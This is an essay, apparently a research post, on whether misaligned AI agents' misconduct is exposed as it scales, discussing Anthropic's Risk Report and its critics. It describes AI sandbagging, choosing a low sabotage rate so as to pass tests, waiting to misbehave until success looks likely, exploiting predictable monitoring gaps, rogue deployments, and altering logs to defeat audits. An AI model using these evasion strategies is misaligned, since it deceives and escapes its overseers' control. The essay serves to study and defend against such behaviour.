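Suppose an agent that can complete 50% of its research tasks deliberately completes only 47%. Random variation would hide the three-point shortfall until supervisors had seen about 1,100 tasks, when it would reach two standard deviations. They would also have to know that the agent could complete 50%, which nobody knows for a new model. A 1-in-1,000 daily chance of exposure may therefore be a large overestimate for this kind of harm.

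A large population of agents uses computing time that appears in somebody's records. It also produces more messages and errors than a small one and has more contact with other systems, which it may overload, as the Hugging Face agents did.

### The race between expansion and shutdown

Agents keep working after discovery until somebody stops them. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours, so almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began.

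Two and a half hours is very short next to Madoff's sixteen years, and a group that doubled every day would grow by only about 7% in that time. With a response lag of three days, the same group would grow eightfold, from an average of 700 agents at discovery to about 5,600 by the time anybody acted. A group that doubled every week would grow by only about a third in three days.

The company may also be unable to stop every agent at once. To shrink a group that doubles daily, staff have to shut down more than half of the agents each day, but 10% a day is enough if the group doubles weekly. This is why METR asks whether a deployment could survive a determined shutdown as well as whether it could stay hidden. A company that can cut off all its agents' computing power at once doesn't have to outpace their growth, provided none of them has reached computers elsewhere.

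Response lag has little effect on a single act that is already complete. If an agent has corrupted research, the harm can continue after the company stops the agent, because other people may have relied on its results. Staff would have to work out which results were false and which later work relied on them, and this could take longer than finding the agent responsible.

### An agent that expects monitoring

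So far the agent has expanded without considering the odds of being caught. A more calculating agent might limit its expansion, like a thief who takes only small sums.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that is deciding whether to use an AI coding assistant. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If the assistant writes no deliberately insecure code in 1,000 tests, the company uses it for 10,000 real tasks.

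Suppose first that a misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of its tasks regardless of the consequences. It has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing every test, so an assistant that passes is almost certainly aligned.

Now suppose that the assistant chooses its rate of sabotage, p, but can't tell tests from real tasks. It gains one point for each real task it sabotages and nothing if the company rejects it. Its expected gain is

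(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p,

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. An assistant that sabotages about one task in 1,000 passes all the tests 37% of the time, and then sabotages about ten real tasks.

One can read this result as good news. Testing reduces the average number of sabotaged tasks from all 10,000 to fewer than four, and the company rejects the assistant 63% of the time. Most of the reduction comes from the threat of detection, since even an assistant that passes has to behave well almost all the time.

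The result also makes a clean record much less reassuring. An assistant that passes 1,000 tests has a 27% chance of being misaligned, down from 50% before the tests. A company that assumed a fixed 1% rate of sabotage would estimate the chance at about 0.004%.

If the assistant can always recognise a test, it behaves perfectly until the company deploys it, so passing proves nothing. If it can only sometimes tell tests from real tasks, the value of testing depends on which of them contain the clues. Suppose some real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. The assistant may then do best by behaving well until it sees one, and running more tests won't expose it. If instead some tests contain a sign that they are tests, a task without one is more likely to be real. The assistant may then misbehave in the more realistic tests, where the company can catch it.

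Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models too literally. In their main example, for instance, the company recognises every act of sabotage. But if the assistant has a harmful option that looks innocent, it will choose that option however many tests the company runs.

Monitoring after deployment changes the calculation again, because the agent has to keep restraining itself. If β is above 1, taking less at a time yields more in total, but only if the wrongdoer can carry on for long enough. With a β of 1.5 and a job that ends after six months, a bookkeeper who takes $10,000 a month averages about $52,000 in total, while one who takes $40,000 a month averages about $91,000.

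Retiring each model after a few months limits the damage a patient agent can do. It also gives the agent a reason to hurry, unless the agent expects a successor to continue its work. An agent that hurries should be easier to catch.

Good behaviour under monitoring is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave without it. A company whose agents have caused no trouble for a year might trust them with more access and fewer checks. If the agents had behaved well only because they feared detection, the company would be removing that deterrent just as they became able to do more harm.

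### Does scale expose misconduct, or will capability outrun monitoring?

*Risk Report* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the most detailed published argument that misconduct is more likely to be discovered as it grows. The report was published in August and covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous edition. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

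*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, sets out the central argument in four steps:

1. A model that set out to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times.
2. Many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors its agents.
3. The monitors would probably detect at least one.
4. Staff would then probably prevent the catastrophe.

The first three steps restate the repeated-acts formula in words. The argument needs all four steps to hold, so it is weaker than any one step suggests. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

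Anthropic applies this argument only to harm it could reverse, and treats widespread sandbagging separately. It argues that irreversible harm would most likely come from a model copying itself to outside computers or running a persistent rogue deployment, and that staff would probably stop either one in time. These limits are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which repeated chances of detection did little to prevent a single act.

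The argument also relies on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. The absence of evidence for serious misalignment is reassuring only if the models lack such capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated these capabilities, and that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

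In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says covert capabilities are probably weak for now, but he finds much of the argument for this unconvincing. Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins during testing until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so Mowshowitz asks why it should expect to notice the next problem. He also doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate. If it didn't, monitors might flag it without anyone recognising its importance.

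His most serious objection is that a capable model might not attempt a harmful strategy until it expected to succeed, much as people delay an irreversible gamble until the odds look good or they have no choice. Even excellent monitors would then have no series of clumsy early failures to catch, and the first step of Anthropic's argument would fail.

Cases of human fraud partly support both sides. Crundwell, Walters and Sachdeva all risked early exposure with small thefts, but they stole large sums only after gaining more control over the checks.

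Much of the disagreement arises because people focus on different parts of the simple model. Those who expect scale to expose misconduct are talking about β, because they think every extra agent or act adds risk. Those who expect capability to improve faster than monitoring are mostly talking about *a*, the hazard at one unit of scale, which falls as agents get better at concealment. Both could be right. If each new generation of models halves *a* while β stays at 1, the third new generation can carry out eight times as much hidden activity at the same odds of discovery. Monitors also improve, so the outcome depends on whether they keep pace.

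The agents' abilities seem to be growing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's view that agents are bad at hiding wrongdoing, but also Mowshowitz's view that companies don't look for it carefully. Rein judges that current AI systems are still relatively bad at concealment, because the agents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs. But some of that evidence went unread for months, and the known incidents exclude any that agents concealed well, so Rein's judgement may be too optimistic. I would trust the argument from scale for a large population of today's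 agents, but much less for sabotage by one agent that knows what its monitor looks for.

### How overseers can make expansion riskier

Better monitors raise *a*, which helps against schemes of every size. Raising β requires checks that become more likely to expose a scheme as it grows.

Random audits are a good start, because a group that does ten times as much work is about ten times as likely to appear in the sample. Suppose auditors examine 1% of all agent-days, chosen at random, and recognise half of the misconduct they see. Each unauthorised agent-day then has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and the chance that 1,000 of them all go undetected is less than 1%. But the auditors must draw the sample from records of everything that ran on the company's computers, because a list of authorised agents would not include a rogue deployment.

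Random review should also cover activity that looks harmless. Anthropic's monitoring leaves out some activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. Mowshowitz argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, so that no agent can be certain of avoiding it. Gaps in oversight can also last, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, notes that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked one in its automatic filters for chemical and biological risks.

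Reviewers' time also limits detection. Anthropic's researchers manually review around 50 agent sessions a week, after an automatic second stage has cut the number of false alarms by a factor of about 185. Mowshowitz reports that in two cases this stage also discarded most of the genuine detections. That may be worthwhile if the losses are random, since the reviewers could never read all the alerts. But if the stage always discards the same kind of misconduct, an agent could repeat it indefinitely.

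Comparing totals with a forecast can make β very high over a certain range. Suppose a company runs 10,000 authorised agents and its computing bill normally varies by about 2% from month to month. Ten extra agents would add 0.1% to the bill and nobody would notice, but a thousand would add 10%, which somebody should have to explain. The check works only if the agents can't alter the bill or the forecast.

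Overseers can also look for connections between minor alerts. Suppose each unauthorised agent has a 1% daily chance of producing a minor alert, and investigators act only when at least two arrive on the same day. A group of ten agents faces a 0.4% daily chance of investigation and a group of twenty faces 1.7%, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the risk and β is about 2.

However, a high β isn't worth having if it comes from ignoring small schemes. If the investigators acted on every alert, β would be slightly below 1, but both groups would be far more likely to be caught, with daily chances of about 10% and 18%. Linking alerts is useful when investigators can't follow up each one, and it should be done in addition to any checks they already make on single alerts.

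New contacts make expansion riskier only if they can reach someone with the power to stop the agents. The German wiki's moderators apparently couldn't reach anyone who could. A public contact point at each AI company, with staff able to trace and halt an agent, would have made the wiki a real risk to OpenAI's agents. Inside a company, using agents built on different models would make it more likely that one reports the others.

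Outside reviewers need enough access to find what the company has missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the company's account of its monitoring is in much the same position as the auditors who relied on Crundwell's invoices. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the later review of automated research.

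Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct by people or models. This would make it harder for a growing group to find unmonitored places to act, but it would also make the logs a more valuable target. Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. If an agent can change those records, it can defeat the audits, the totals and the linked alerts all at once, and adding more agents to the scheme may no longer raise the risk of discovery.
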